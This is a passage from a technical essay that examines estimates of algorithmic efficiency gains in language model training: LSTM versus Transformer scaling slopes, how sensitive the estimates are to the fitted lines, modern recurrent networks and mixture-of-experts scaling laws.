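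The estimate also assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule until 2022. Gopher, the model whose budget Chinchilla was meant to match, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP by the 6ND rule. The Kaplan rule would have prescribed about 720 billion parameters and 115 billion tokens for that budget. By M(C), that split would have wasted compute by a factor of 13. Hoffmann and colleagues' law gives a factor of about 4 for Gopher's actual parameter and token counts.

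So Gopher's developers were already much closer to the best split than they would have been if they had followed the rule. One model can't show what every developer did, but the figure of 18 at 10^24 FLOP seems closer to the extra compute needed when following the rule exactly than to a reduction developers actually achieved.

The split between the Transformer and rebalancing also depends on the constants used. Gundlach and colleagues note that Besiroglu and colleagues reanalysed Hoffmann and colleagues' data in 2024 and got a floor of 1.8 nats instead of 1.69. The difference is about a quarter of the reducible loss in the example above. Gundlach and colleagues also combine two inconsistent scaling laws, because their rebalancing step uses Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154, while their experiments gave 0.089 for the same kind of network on different text with a different tokenizer.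 None of this affects the total, which depends on the two fitted lines.

### How much the slope matters

Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the slopes by making the gap between the Transformer's and the LSTM's exponents 25 per cent narrower and 25 per cent wider. How much the total changes depends on which point of the line is held fixed when its slope changes.

Anchoring changes the exponent in A·C^(−α) and adjusts A so that the loss at some budget inside the tested range, such as 10^16 FLOP, stays at its measured value. Changing only the exponent is simpler, but A is the reducible loss at a budget of 1 FLOP, so this holds the line fixed at a point fifteen orders of magnitude below the experiments. The line then no longer passes through the results at the budgets the researchers tested.

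The published ranges fit a change of about 0.0065 in the LSTM's exponent, a quarter of the difference between its exponent and the modern Transformer's. The losses in the table use that change.

| Gap between exponents | Point that stays still | LSTM's reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP (nats) | Total gain in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | – | 3.36 | 3,360 |
| 25% narrower | 10^16 FLOP | 3.36 | 485 |
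| 25% wider | 10^16 FLOP | 3.36 | 35,860 |
| 25% narrower | 1 FLOP | 2.65 | 17 |
| 25% wider | 1 FLOP | 4.27 | 2.16 million |

The range from 17 to 2.16 million isn't a realistic measure of uncertainty. The low end requires LSTMs that do 0.7 nats better at 10^16 FLOP than the ones the researchers trained. A total of 17 would also leave only about 7 for the switch from the LSTM, less than the 13 that the fitted lines already give at the top of the LSTM's tested range.

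The anchored range is the more credible one, but it still spans a factor of 74. I am more worried that very small changes to the fitted line can produce that spread. If the line's slope changes by 0.0065 while its value at 10^16 FLOP stays fixed, the line moves by 1.5 per cent at 10^17 FLOP and by less than 2 per cent at the smallest LSTM's budget. For the larger models, that is about 0.04 nats. If more careful tuning could have improved the large LSTMs by 1.5 per cent, and the small ones' results were slightly too favourable, the total would be about 500.

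The 95 per cent interval for the LSTM's exponent is much narrower, at plus or minus 0.001. That error alone would put the anchored total between about 2,500 and 4,600. But the interval covers only scatter around the fitted line, and may understate even that, because neighbouring points on a compute-optimal envelope can come from the same training run.

The spread between studies gives a better idea of how uncertain an exponent is. Porian and colleagues' values for Transformers alone differ by up to 0.014, more than half the 0.026 gap between the modern Transformer and the LSTM. Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154 is even further away. Some of this variation comes from the text and the tokenizer, which would probably shift both designs' exponents, so the gap may well be steadier than either exponent, but we can't check this without LSTM results from other laboratories.

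Gundlach and colleagues also refitted the lines with irreducible losses from 1.6 to 2.2 nats and found that this changed the total far less than the slope did. The test changes the irreducible loss for all designs at once, so it doesn't cover the case where the LSTM levels off at a higher loss than the Transformer.

The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the log gain in all these cases. They make up 85 to 91 per cent of it in the anchored cases and two thirds even at the absurd total of 17, because the rest of the gain is only a factor of 2.6. The claim that most of the counted progress came from changes whose value depends on scale is therefore much safer than the claim that the progress totals 3,360-fold. But it still depends on the lines continuing to diverge beyond the tested range, which every case in the table assumes.

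### Why the total fell by half

An earlier version of the result was about twice as large. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues account for a 6,930-fold gain over the same period, with close to 90 per cent of the log gain coming from scale-dependent changes. In the current text, from November 2026, the figures are 3,360-fold and 88 per cent.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a commentary from August 2026, reports two other figures from the early version, a gain of 91 at 2017 budgets and a total of 21,400 at 2025 budgets. The 2025 total is close to Ho and colleagues' 22,000, but their estimate ends in 2023. The early version's figure for that year was 6,930, so it did not account for the whole of their estimate.

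| Comparison | Early version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to modern Transformer, about 10^15 FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| LSTM to Transformer, 2017 budget | 91 | 77 |
| All changes, 2023 budget | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| All changes, 2025 budget (2 × 10^23 FLOP) | 21,400 | about 8,500 |

The 8,500 comes from the formula for g(C) and the factor of 2.6, as the equivalent of the older figure.

The small-scale gain rose by a quarter, the 2017 figure fell by 15 per cent, and the 2023 figure fell by half. Figures shift this way when the gap between two slopes narrows and the lines still pass near the data. The rest of the calculation seems to have stayed much the same. In a summary of the early version, MIT FutureTech attributes 91 per cent of the gains at the 2025 budget to the two scale-dependent changes. On a log scale, the remaining 9 per cent of the 21,400-fold gain is a factor of about 2.5,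 close to the current 2.6.

If nothing else changed, a reduction of about 0.004 in the gap between the exponents is enough to explain the difference. That is well within the 25 per cent change the researchers tested in their sensitivity analysis. A change of the kind they tested has therefore already happened once, and further experiments could easily move the total by another factor of two.

The cause of the change in slopes is less clear. The early version trained the 2017-style Transformer with a batch size of 64 and the Adam optimizer, while the current version uses a batch size of 128 and AdamW. Gundlach and colleagues found a negligible difference between Adam and AdamW in their setting, so batch size is the more likely cause of the two, but no published comparison isolates its effect.

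The wording has become more cautious along with the number. In the ICML abstract, the scaling experiments "reveal" that scale-dependent algorithms explain much of the gap to Ho and colleagues' estimate, whereas in the current one they "provide evidence" that such algorithms can explain it. The current abstract also omits the total and refers to "the majority of efficiency gains". That is true on a logarithmic scale, since the logarithm of 3,360 is 81 per cent of the logarithm of 22,000, but 3,360 is only 15 per cent of 22,000.

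### Epoch AI's objection

Epoch AI's newsletter, discussing the early version, describes the method as "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, but the conclusions went up to 10^23. The post's author also co-wrote the earlier paper by Ho and colleagues and criticises it too, so the post isn't a defence of the 22,000 figure.

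The objection goes beyond the usual warning about extrapolation, because if trend lines that are parallel at one scale may diverge at another, diverging lines may also become parallel again.

If the LSTM's slope became as steep as the 2017-style Transformer's just beyond the largest LSTM run, the gain would stay at about 13, and the total with everything else would be about 33. On the fitted lines, the gain instead grows to 1,309, so a factor of about 13 lies within the data and a further factor of about 100 rests on extrapolation. I don't know of a reason why the slopes should converge at exactly that point, and 33 isn't a likely answer, but it is the total if we count only the measured gain.

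Five orders of magnitude understates how far the paper's estimate is extrapolated, because it counts only the Transformer's line. That line is the safer one to extend, since many developers have trained Transformers at 10^23 FLOP and above. The LSTM's line has to be extended at least three orders of magnitude further, and there are no LSTMs at those budgets to compare it with.

Epoch AI also objects that the paper takes its estimate for better data from the literature instead of measuring it, and that it leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. The 3,360 figure isn't meant to include better data or post-training, so neither objection makes it wrong, but both limit what it can explain. The newsletter still concludes that the results lend "quite a bit of weight" to scale dependence as one reason measured progress has been so fast.

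Gundlach and colleagues concede much of this in their limitations section. They write that their experiments are small, but only slightly smaller than those in papers that first explored many of these innovations, such as the 2017 study by Melis and colleagues from which they took their LSTM recipe. This is a fair defence of the measurements but not of the extrapolation, because comparing two designs at one scale involves no claim about budgets a hundred thousand times larger.

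Their best argument is that their Transformer exponent agrees with that of Porian and colleagues, but this supports only the Transformer line, not the other one. They acknowledge that a set of "golden" hyperparameters could narrow the gap or even change how it scales.

Training an LSTM with 10^19 FLOP, about a two-millionth of GPT-4's estimated budget, could settle part of the dispute. That is a hundred times the budget of the largest LSTM so far, and the fitted line predicts a reducible loss of 2.12 nats at that scale. If the LSTM's slope matched the Transformer's from 10^17 FLOP onwards, the loss would be 1.91 nats, and a difference of 0.2 nats is easy to measure. The hard part would be tuning the LSTM well enough that a loss of 2.12 nats could be attributed to the architecture rather than to poor tuning.

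## How the choice of baseline changes the answer

Even a perfectly measured LSTM curve would only show how the Transformer compares with the LSTM. Using a different reference algorithm changes the measured gain and can also change how fast methods seem to be improving.

### One series of models, two rates of progress

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers. The design stays the same every year, while training compute grows 4.1-fold annually, following the trend for notable models. The compute-equivalent gain of the series rises by about 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs. It doesn't rise when measured against dense Transformers, in which every token passes through all the parameters, because Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts as worth a constant factor of two.

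The table works through three years, starting from their total gain of 3,360 in 2023 and going back at 63 per cent a year.

| Year | Mixture-of-experts budget (FLOP) | LSTM budget for the same loss | Gain over LSTM | Dense Transformer budget for the same loss | Gain over dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.7 × 10^20 | 9.8 × 10^23 | 1,270 | 1.5 × 10^21 | 2 |
| 2022 | 3.2 × 10^21 | 6.5 × 10^24 | 2,060 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 2 |
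| 2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 3,360 | 2.6 × 10^22 | 2 |

Because the LSTM's curve is flatter, its compute budget has to grow 6.7-fold a year to keep up with a Transformer whose budget grows 4.1-fold. The ratio of these growth rates, 1.63, looks like algorithmic progress, even though nothing new is invented between one row and the next.

The 63 per cent figure is approximate. Gundlach and colleagues report gains over the LSTM of 77 at the 2017 budget and 1,309 at the 2023 budget, which imply growth of 60 per cent a year, while their rounded exponents for the modern Transformer and the LSTM give 73 per cent. They also compare the series with a Transformer that follows the Kaplan rule. By their rebalancing formula, that rule wastes a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, 5.8 at the 2024 budget and 9.7 at the 2025 budget, so this baseline also gives growth of about 60 per cent a year, but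 for a different reason.

An estimate that uses the LSTM as its baseline can therefore be correct, and can keep rising as long as budgets rise, without helping a developer who already uses Transformers. Researchers may also run out of ideas, but that is a separate problem, and the measured rate would stay at 63 per cent even if they already had.

### What would have replaced the Transformer?

The gain over the LSTM measures how much compute developers saved by replacing the networks they were using in 2017. It equals the amount AI would have lost without the Transformer only if developers would otherwise have kept using the 2017 LSTM, even with compute budgets a million times larger, and never found anything better.

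On the fitted lines, switching from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer is worth a factor of 1,309 at the 2023 budget. If researchers without the Transformer had developed a recurrent network half as efficient as the Transformer by then, its invention would be worth a factor of 2 at that budget. If their network had matched the Transformer, the factor would be 1, and the loss from not having the Transformer would have been the years they took to catch up.

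Some of the techniques needed for an alternative already existed. GNMT, for example, used attention alongside its LSTM layers. Recurrent networks that can process a whole text in parallel go back to work from 2017, according to *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026). The parallel algorithm behind many of them dates from the 1980s.

But today's alternatives also borrow heavily from the Transformer. xLSTM alternates its recurrent layers with the same kind of feed-forward layers that Transformers use, and it was trained with methods that researchers worked out on Transformers. These networks show what recurrence can do after years of Transformer research. Without that research, similar designs might have arrived much later, or they might have arrived sooner because more people would have been working on them.

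### Modern recurrent networks at matched compute

An LSTM must process a text in order because its state passes through non-linear functions at every token. Many newer recurrent networks make each update linear in the state. Linear steps can be grouped in any way, so a chip can process different parts of a text at the same time and then combine the results. State-space models such as Mamba rely on this, as do linear attention and the cell used in the largest xLSTM models.

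Gated DeltaNet, or GDN, is a more elaborate relative of linear attention. Its state is a matrix S that associates key vectors k with value vectors v. In the version that Merrill and colleagues use, each token changes the state as follows:

S_t = α_t · S_(t−1) · (I − 2β_t · k_t · k_t^T) + v_t · k_t^T

Here I is the identity matrix, and α_t and β_t are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each token. The factor α_t shrinks old content. The bracket weakens, erases or reverses the value stored under the key k_t, and the last term adds the new value under that key. To read from the state, the network multiplies it by a query vector. Plain linear attention only adds new values, so old ones accumulate and interfere with one another.

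*xLSTM Scaling Laws* compares xLSTM with Transformers over an unusually wide range, using 672 training runs with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters and budgets from 2.8 × 10^18 to 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The largest budget is more than six times the 2023 trend budget, so comparing the two architectures at the 2023 trend budget needs no extrapolation. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the Transformer at equal compute throughout the range.

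The fitted exponents lie between 0.046 and 0.050 for both designs. They describe the total loss, without subtracting the irreducible loss, so they aren't comparable with the 0.067 and 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues found. But the ratio between two designs' exponents is roughly comparable, because subtracting the same irreducible loss steepens both curves in the same proportion at any given loss. xLSTM's exponent is 94 to 98 per cent of the Transformer's, depending on the number of training tokens per parameter, while the old LSTM's is only 72 per cent.

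Taken literally, xLSTM's slightly smaller exponents mean its compute advantage shrinks by 5 to 13 per cent with every tenfold increase in budget. The 5 per cent figure comes from a difference of 0.001 between rounded exponents, so the lower end of the range could easily be zero.

Much of xLSTM's advantage seems to come from the compute that attention requires. The study counts every operation instead of using the 6ND rule, and at its usual sequence length of 8,192 tokens, attention uses a noticeable share of a Transformer's compute. An xLSTM can use that compute for a larger network. When the researchers trained on sequences of 2,048 to 16,384 tokens, the best Transformer for a given amount of compute became much smaller as sequences grew, while the best xLSTM stayed about the same size.

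The result needs independent confirmation. Some of the researchers helped develop xLSTM, and they compared the models only on loss, not on tasks. Their Transformers also used full attention in every layer. Many recent models save compute by letting most layers look back over only a limited window of text, and using such models in the comparison would narrow the gap.

Merrill and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, compared such a Transformer, their own Olmo 3, with a pure GDN network and a hybrid that uses GDN in three of every four layers and attention in the fourth. For the scaling study, they trained all three designs at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. They measured each model at five points in training, from half to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter.

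They fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' two-term formula to each design. The last column combines the two exponents into a single exponent for compute, assuming the best split between parameters and tokens.

| Design | Parameter exponent | Data exponent | Implied compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Pure GDN | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

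The differences between the fitted exponents are not statistically significant. Each fit also has its own irreducible loss, and a lower irreducible loss can offset a smaller exponent, so the last column doesn't show that GDN falls behind as budgets grow.

When Merrill and colleagues fixed all the exponents at 0.22, the difference that stood out was in the coefficient of the data term, which was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the Transformer. Other things being equal, the Transformer would need (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22), or about 1.8, times as many training tokens to match the hybrid. At 10^22 FLOP, they projected a loss of 2.267 nats for the hybrid and 2.308 for the Transformer, but this difference is less certain because its 95 per cent interval includes zero.

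They also trained a 7-billion-parameter hybrid on up to 6 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP. It matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.5. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and their training settings differed slightly, but it was made at about a million times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run.

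The evidence for a network with no attention is weaker. Merrill and colleagues project that a pure GDN network with 1 billion parameters would need about 1.2 times as many tokens as a Transformer to reach a loss of 2.474 nats. At 70 billion parameters, they project that the Transformer would need 1.7 times as many tokens as the GDN network, but this is far outside the tested range. The choice of recurrent layer also matters, since hybrids built on GDN scaled better than hybrids built on Mamba in their smaller experiments.

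These results make it hard to argue that AI would be hundreds of times less efficient today without the Transformer. If something like xLSTM had been available instead, the long-run loss in compute efficiency during training might have been close to zero. The argument is even stronger for a hybrid, though somebody would first have had to combine recurrence and attention in the right way without the Transformer as a precedent.

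### What a fixed-size state forgets

A modern recurrent network can match a Transformer's average loss and still be worse at retrieving exact details, because its fixed-size state stores far less information about earlier tokens than attention does. Merrill and colleagues calculate that, for a text of 32,000 tokens, a full attention layer stores 512 mebibytes and a recurrent GDN layer stores about one mebibyte.

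They tested the consequences with short programs. In one test, the model had to report one entry from a list of zeros and ones. The pure GDN network was right 83 per cent of the time on lists of 64 entries and 68 per cent on lists of 128, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The Transformer was nearly perfect. In another test, the program repeatedly changed the values of a few variables, and the model had to report the final value of one. GDN stayed nearly perfect, while the Transformer got rapidly worse as the number of changes grew. The hybrid did well on both tests.

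The same pattern appears in ordinary text. In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) calculated the loss of Olmo 3 and the 7-billion-parameter hybrid on each token. The hybrid's advantage was 0.038 nats on content words such as nouns and verbs and 0.024 nats on function words such as "the" and "of". The advantage almost disappeared on long phrases that had already appeared in the text. In development runs with 1-billion-parameter models, a pure recurrent network was worse at copying earlier text than the models with attention.

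The compute-equivalent gain from attention depends on the text used to measure it. The same models will show a larger gain from attention on text with a lot of repetition than on text with little.

A few attention layers may be enough to deal with poor recall. Merrill and colleagues extended the 7-billion-parameter hybrid and Olmo 3 to long texts in the same way. On RULER, a set of tests that require models to find and use information in long texts, the hybrid then scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was ahead, with 95.8 against 92.8. These scores don't cover networks without any attention, which would have the most trouble with recall.

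### Is recurrence to blame for the LSTM's slope?

The LSTM's shallow scaling slope probably comes more from its old design, and perhaps from how Gundlach and colleagues trained it, than from recurrence itself. xLSTM and GDN are also recurrent, carrying a fixed-size state from token to token, but neither has a similarly shallow slope.

It is still possible that linear recurrence scales well and the LSTM's non-linear recurrence doesn't. *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing this. The Apple team trained 7-billion-parameter networks, some based on the LSTM and others on the GRU, a simpler gated design, and reports perplexity comparable to that of Transformers and Mamba2 models of similar size.

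The lines fitted by Gundlach and colleagues would predict a very different result. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. At that budget, the LSTM's predicted loss is 0.57 nats higher than the modern Transformer's, which would make its perplexity about 75 per cent higher. However, Danieli and colleagues changed the LSTM to make it easier to train, merging two of its gates and simplifying how the parts of its state affect one another. Comparable results at one size also don't show how fast each architecture improves with compute. Their work shows that a non-linear recurrent network can be competitive at this scale, but it doesn't show that the 2017 LSTM would have been.

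Merrill and colleagues propose a theory that gives another way to interpret the LSTM's slope. They build on a model in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks, some common and some rare. A network learns the common tasks first, and because task frequencies follow a power law, the loss does too. The scaling exponent then depends on the data, not the architecture. An architecture that handles some tasks badly needs more parameters or tokens to learn them, or never learns them fully and levels off at a higher loss.

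If an LSTM did level off at a higher loss, fitting it with the Transformer's floor would make its slope look too shallow. Between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP, a curve with the Transformer's exponent of 0.093 and a floor of about 2.8 nats would look like one with an exponent of 0.067 if it were fitted with a floor of 1.9. That is a very large difference in floors, and Gundlach and colleagues got a floor close to 1.9 when they let the LSTM's vary, so a higher floor can't easily explain the whole gap. A smaller difference could explain part of it, since their LSTMs' losses were too far above the floor for the fit to locate it precisely.

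The theory attributes the hybrid's advantage to the extra kinds of computation the hybrid can express. But a version of GDN that researchers believe to be less expressive scaled about as well when Merrill and colleagues used it. Something else about GDN, such as more stable training, may be responsible for the advantage.

### What counting FLOP leaves out

A gain measured in FLOP doesn't reflect how efficiently each design uses a chip. An LSTM processes only one token per text at each step, which may be too little work to keep the chip running at full speed. Developers can process many texts together, but batches that are too large harm training.

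The time a training run takes is

time = FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

where utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. The gain in time is therefore the gain in FLOP multiplied by the ratio of the two designs' utilisation. Suppose a Transformer runs at 40 per cent utilisation and an LSTM at 8 per cent, figures invented for illustration. A 15-fold gain in FLOP then becomes a 75-fold gain in chip time, and in cost if the developer rents chips by the hour.

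Danieli and colleagues show how much of this handicap is avoidable. They treat the states at all positions as unknowns in one large system of equations. Their method starts with a guess for every state, approximates the equations by linear ones, solves those in parallel and repeats. Three rounds were enough for their networks. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each round takes 13 parallel steps, because 8,192 is 2^13, so three rounds take 39. An ordinary LSTM would need 8,192 sequential steps.

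The method does more arithmetic in total, so its compute-equivalent gain is below 1, even though it runs up to 665 times faster than the simplest step-by-step implementation. Its advantage over carefully written LSTM code would be smaller. Still, the speedup suggests that non-linear recurrent networks won't always be slow to train. Without the Transformer, researchers would have had a strong incentive to find such a method sooner.

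FlashAttention has a similar effect for Transformers. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head computes a table of about 67 million scores, one for each pair of tokens. A straightforward program writes this table to the chip's main memory and reads it back, so the chip spends much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough to fit in the chip's fast memory and never stores the whole table.

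It barely changes the FLOP needed for training (a gain of about 1x), but it made training about 1.5 times as fast in the larger model that Sanderson and colleagues tested. For a developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline, this is as useful as cutting FLOP by a third. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out such savings in time and energy.

Counting FLOP can also hide differences in inference speed. For a prompt of 16,000 tokens, *xLSTM Scaling Laws* reports that xLSTM took 30 to 50 per cent less time than a Transformer of the same size to produce its first token. The time for each later token grew with prompt length for the Transformer but not for xLSTM. With a 16,000-token prompt, the largest xLSTM generated text faster than the smallest Transformer tested.

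### Can a 2014 method be compared at a modern budget?

A more basic objection is that compute multipliers spanning a decade have no clear meaning. Training a model with 2014 methods and a modern amount of compute would not produce a weaker version of a modern model that is useful for the same things. Researchers instead multiply together the gains from many comparisons, each between methods from similar dates and at the amounts of compute used at the time. The total may therefore include gains from improvements that helped small models in 2015 but do nothing for large ones today.

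Suppose method B needs a tenth as much compute as method A to reach a loss of 4 nats, and method C needs a tenth as much as B to reach 3 nats. Multiplying the two gains makes C 100 times as efficient as A, which is correct at 3 nats only if B is still ten times as efficient as A there. If B's advantage has disappeared by that loss, C is only ten times as efficient as A. If it has grown to 50 times, C is 500 times as efficient.

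Gains can validly be multiplied if they all refer to the same loss. At a loss of 3 nats, for example, the gain of C over A is exactly the gain of B over A times the gain of C over B. The objection to multiplying gains therefore applies mainly to estimates that combine gains measured at different losses, or that assume a gain is the same at every loss. This objection is a serious problem for the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose formula gives all methods the same exponents.

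Gundlach and colleagues avoid this problem for the step from the LSTM to the Transformer by reading both curves at the same loss. To do so, they have to extrapolate the LSTM's curve to budgets where nobody has trained one. Their number is therefore uncertain, but it is still meaningful, because an LSTM trained on 10^25 FLOP would reach some particular loss even if nobody ever trains one. The work by Danieli and colleagues has also made a large test more practical.

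The comparison is only partly with old methods. The LSTM in the experiment is a generic design that was available in 2012, but Gundlach and colleagues trained it largely by modern methods, including the AdamW optimizer and a modern tokenizer. These choices make the comparison between architectures fairer, but they probably also make the LSTM much better than anything a developer could have trained in 2014. The experiment therefore estimates what the Transformer adds to modern training practice. To estimate everything that has improved since 2014, the baseline would also have to be trained with the old practices, some of which, such as making many passes over a small collection of text, would make little sense at a modern budget.

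## Mixture-of-experts and other changes since the Transformer

Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts, the most valuable change to the Transformer since 2017 that they count, with a constant twofold gain. Forethought disputes this in a commentary, citing two studies that found gains of about sevenfold and about twentyfold, both growing with compute. Using the sevenfold gain would raise the total for 2023 from 3,360 to about 12,000.

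### How routing saves compute

In an ordinary, dense Transformer, every token passes through all of each feed-forward layer, and these layers hold most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few that score highest. The model can therefore have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

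Ling-mini-beta, a model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 experts in a layer. Each token goes to 12 of them and to one shared expert that processes every token. The model has 17.5 billion parameters in total, but only 0.85 billion are active for each token, so processing a token takes about as much compute as in a dense model with 0.85 billion parameters.

The gain depends on the activation ratio and the granularity. The activation ratio is the share of experts that each token uses, here 13 out of 385, or 3.4 per cent. Granularity is how finely the designer divides the layer into experts. A layer with higher granularity has more and smaller experts, and each token uses more of them, so the compute per token stays about the same.

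### Where the factor of two comes from

Gundlach and colleagues didn't train a mixture-of-experts model, because routing is hard to get right at small scale. They took their estimate of the gain from earlier studies, and their appendix treats a factor of 2 as an upper limit. A 2021 study found a gain of slightly less than 2, but for image recognition, and a 2024 study suggested much less than 2. A third study found a gain of more than 2, but didn't compare models at matched compute.

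The estimate also stops at 2023, and Gundlach and colleagues say that better ways of scaling the number of experts fall outside their period. Both studies that Forethought cites are later. All three figures could therefore be right if the designs improved enough in between, but the scaling law behind the largest figure suggests that better designs explain only part of the difference.

### Working out the gain of 20

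Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, ran more than 100 experiments with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters. In nearly all of them, the experts in a layer together had 64 times as many parameters as the feed-forward layer they replaced. The researchers fitted one formula to these models and another to dense Transformers:

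L = 0.47 + (18.1 + 2.1/G^0.58)/N^0.115 + 30.8/D^0.147 for mixture-of-experts

L = 0.47 + 16.3/N^0.126 + 26.7/D^0.127 for dense models

G is granularity, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the total number of parameters, excluding the token table. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes N as the active parameters, but using active parameters gives losses about 0.6 nats higher than those Krajewski and colleagues list.

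Their list of best configurations includes a model with 1 billion active parameters and a granularity of 16, trained on 29 billion tokens. It takes 1.93 × 10^20 FLOP, including the cost of routing, and reaches a loss of 2.491 nats. To match it, a dense model has to bring its two reducible terms down to a total of 2.021 nats. The cheapest way is to split this almost equally, at about 1.01 nats each:

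N = (16.3/1.01)^(1/0.126) ≈ 3.7 billion parameters

D = (26.7/1.01)^(1/0.127) ≈ 160 billion tokens

This dense model takes about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP to train by the 6ND rule, or 19 times as much. That is close to the 20-fold gain that Krajewski and colleagues report for a mixture-of-experts budget of 10^20 FLOP.

The mixture-of-experts model also needs less than a fifth of the text, but it takes more memory to store. Its feed-forward layers grow 64-fold while attention stays the same, so it has about 43 billion parameters in total, nearly 12 times as many as the dense model. The gain of 19 does not account for this extra memory.

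Finer experts account for only a factor of about 2. The same formula still gives a roughly tenfold gain when experts are as large as the original layer (a granularity of 1). Experts of that size were already standard before 2024, so the study's later date doesn't explain most of its disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues.

Krajewski and colleagues also predict that the gain will exceed 40 above 10^25 FLOP, but this prediction is much less certain. Their largest model had about 86 million active parameters, and training it on their longest schedule would have used only about 7 × 10^19 FLOP. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the published coefficients give a gain of 28. Rounding of the coefficients could just barely explain the difference from 40, if all the rounding errors pushed the gain in the same direction.

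The floor of 0.47 nats is a bigger problem. At 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the formula predicts a loss of 1.37 nats, well below the irreducible losses of 1.7 to 1.9 that other researchers have fitted to English text. Different text and tokenizers could explain some of the gap, but a floor that is too low would distort both curves where they extend far beyond the data.

### A smaller gain that grows faster

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. It held the compute per token constant and varied the number of experts from 2 to 256. More experts gave a lower loss at every budget from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This comparison also did not account for memory use.

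They fitted a formula directly to the compute-equivalent gain, which they call efficiency leverage:

gain = Â^(1.23 − 0.0761·log C + 0.0167·(log G)² − 0.117·log G)

C is the compute budget. Â is approximately the activation ratio plus 0.0163, and the added constant makes the benefit of adding experts level off. As C grows, the exponent becomes more negative, which increases the gain because Â is less than 1. For the same granularity G, experts are half the size under the paper's definition that they are under Krajewski and colleagues' definition.

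For an activation ratio of 3.1 per cent, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10^22 FLOP, Â is 0.047. The exponent is 1.23 − 1.67 + 0.21 − 0.42 = −0.65, which gives a gain of 7.2. Using base 10 for the logarithm of C and base 2 for the logarithm of G reproduces the paper's claim of a gain above 7.

The two laws disagree most at small budgets:

| Mixture-of-experts budget (FLOP) | Gain by Krajewski and colleagues' law | Gain by Tian and colleagues' law |
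|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 16 | 3.2 |
| 1.9 × 10^20 | 19 | 4.9 |
| 6.5 × 10^21 | 21 | 6.9 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 28 | 17 |

The last row is far beyond the range of both sets of experiments. Under both laws the gain grows with compute, by about 8 per cent for every tenfold increase under the first and 26 per cent under the second. Forethought is therefore right that, under the published scaling laws, the gain from mixture-of-experts depends on scale. But this dependence is weak compared with that of the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, where the fitted gain doubles with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

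Tian and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two studies. One is that Krajewski and colleagues used sparser models, in which each token used 1/64 of the expert parameters instead of 1/32. But by Tian and colleagues' formula, an activation ratio of 1/64 would raise the gain at 10^20 FLOP only from 4.6 to 5.5. Differences in tuning are a more likely cause. Tian and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size separately for each budget, whereas they say the earlier study used the same settings throughout. If those settings suited the dense models less well, its measured gain would be too large.

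Tian and colleagues also tested their prediction directly by training Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01 nats. The dense model has 7.2 times as many active parameters, hence the claim of a sevenfold gain.

That ratio leaves out the compute for comparing tokens in attention, which doesn't shrink in proportion to the active parameters. If both models trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the length they support, counting attention lowers the ratio to between 5 and 6. The formula predicts nearly 7 at Ling-mini-beta's budget of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and about 5 at the largest budget used to fit the formula. The test is good evidence that the gain can be well above 2, but it doesn't show much about how fast the gain grows with compute.

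If the gain does grow by 26 per cent with each tenfold increase, Gundlach and colleagues' illustrative series of mixture-of-experts models would appear to improve by about 15 per cent a year relative to dense Transformers, instead of showing no improvement.

### When memory and data are limited too

A developer limited by memory rather than compute can't simply add experts. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared models with the same total parameters, training compute and amount of distinct text. The team, from Fudan University and the AI company StepFun, trained nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion.

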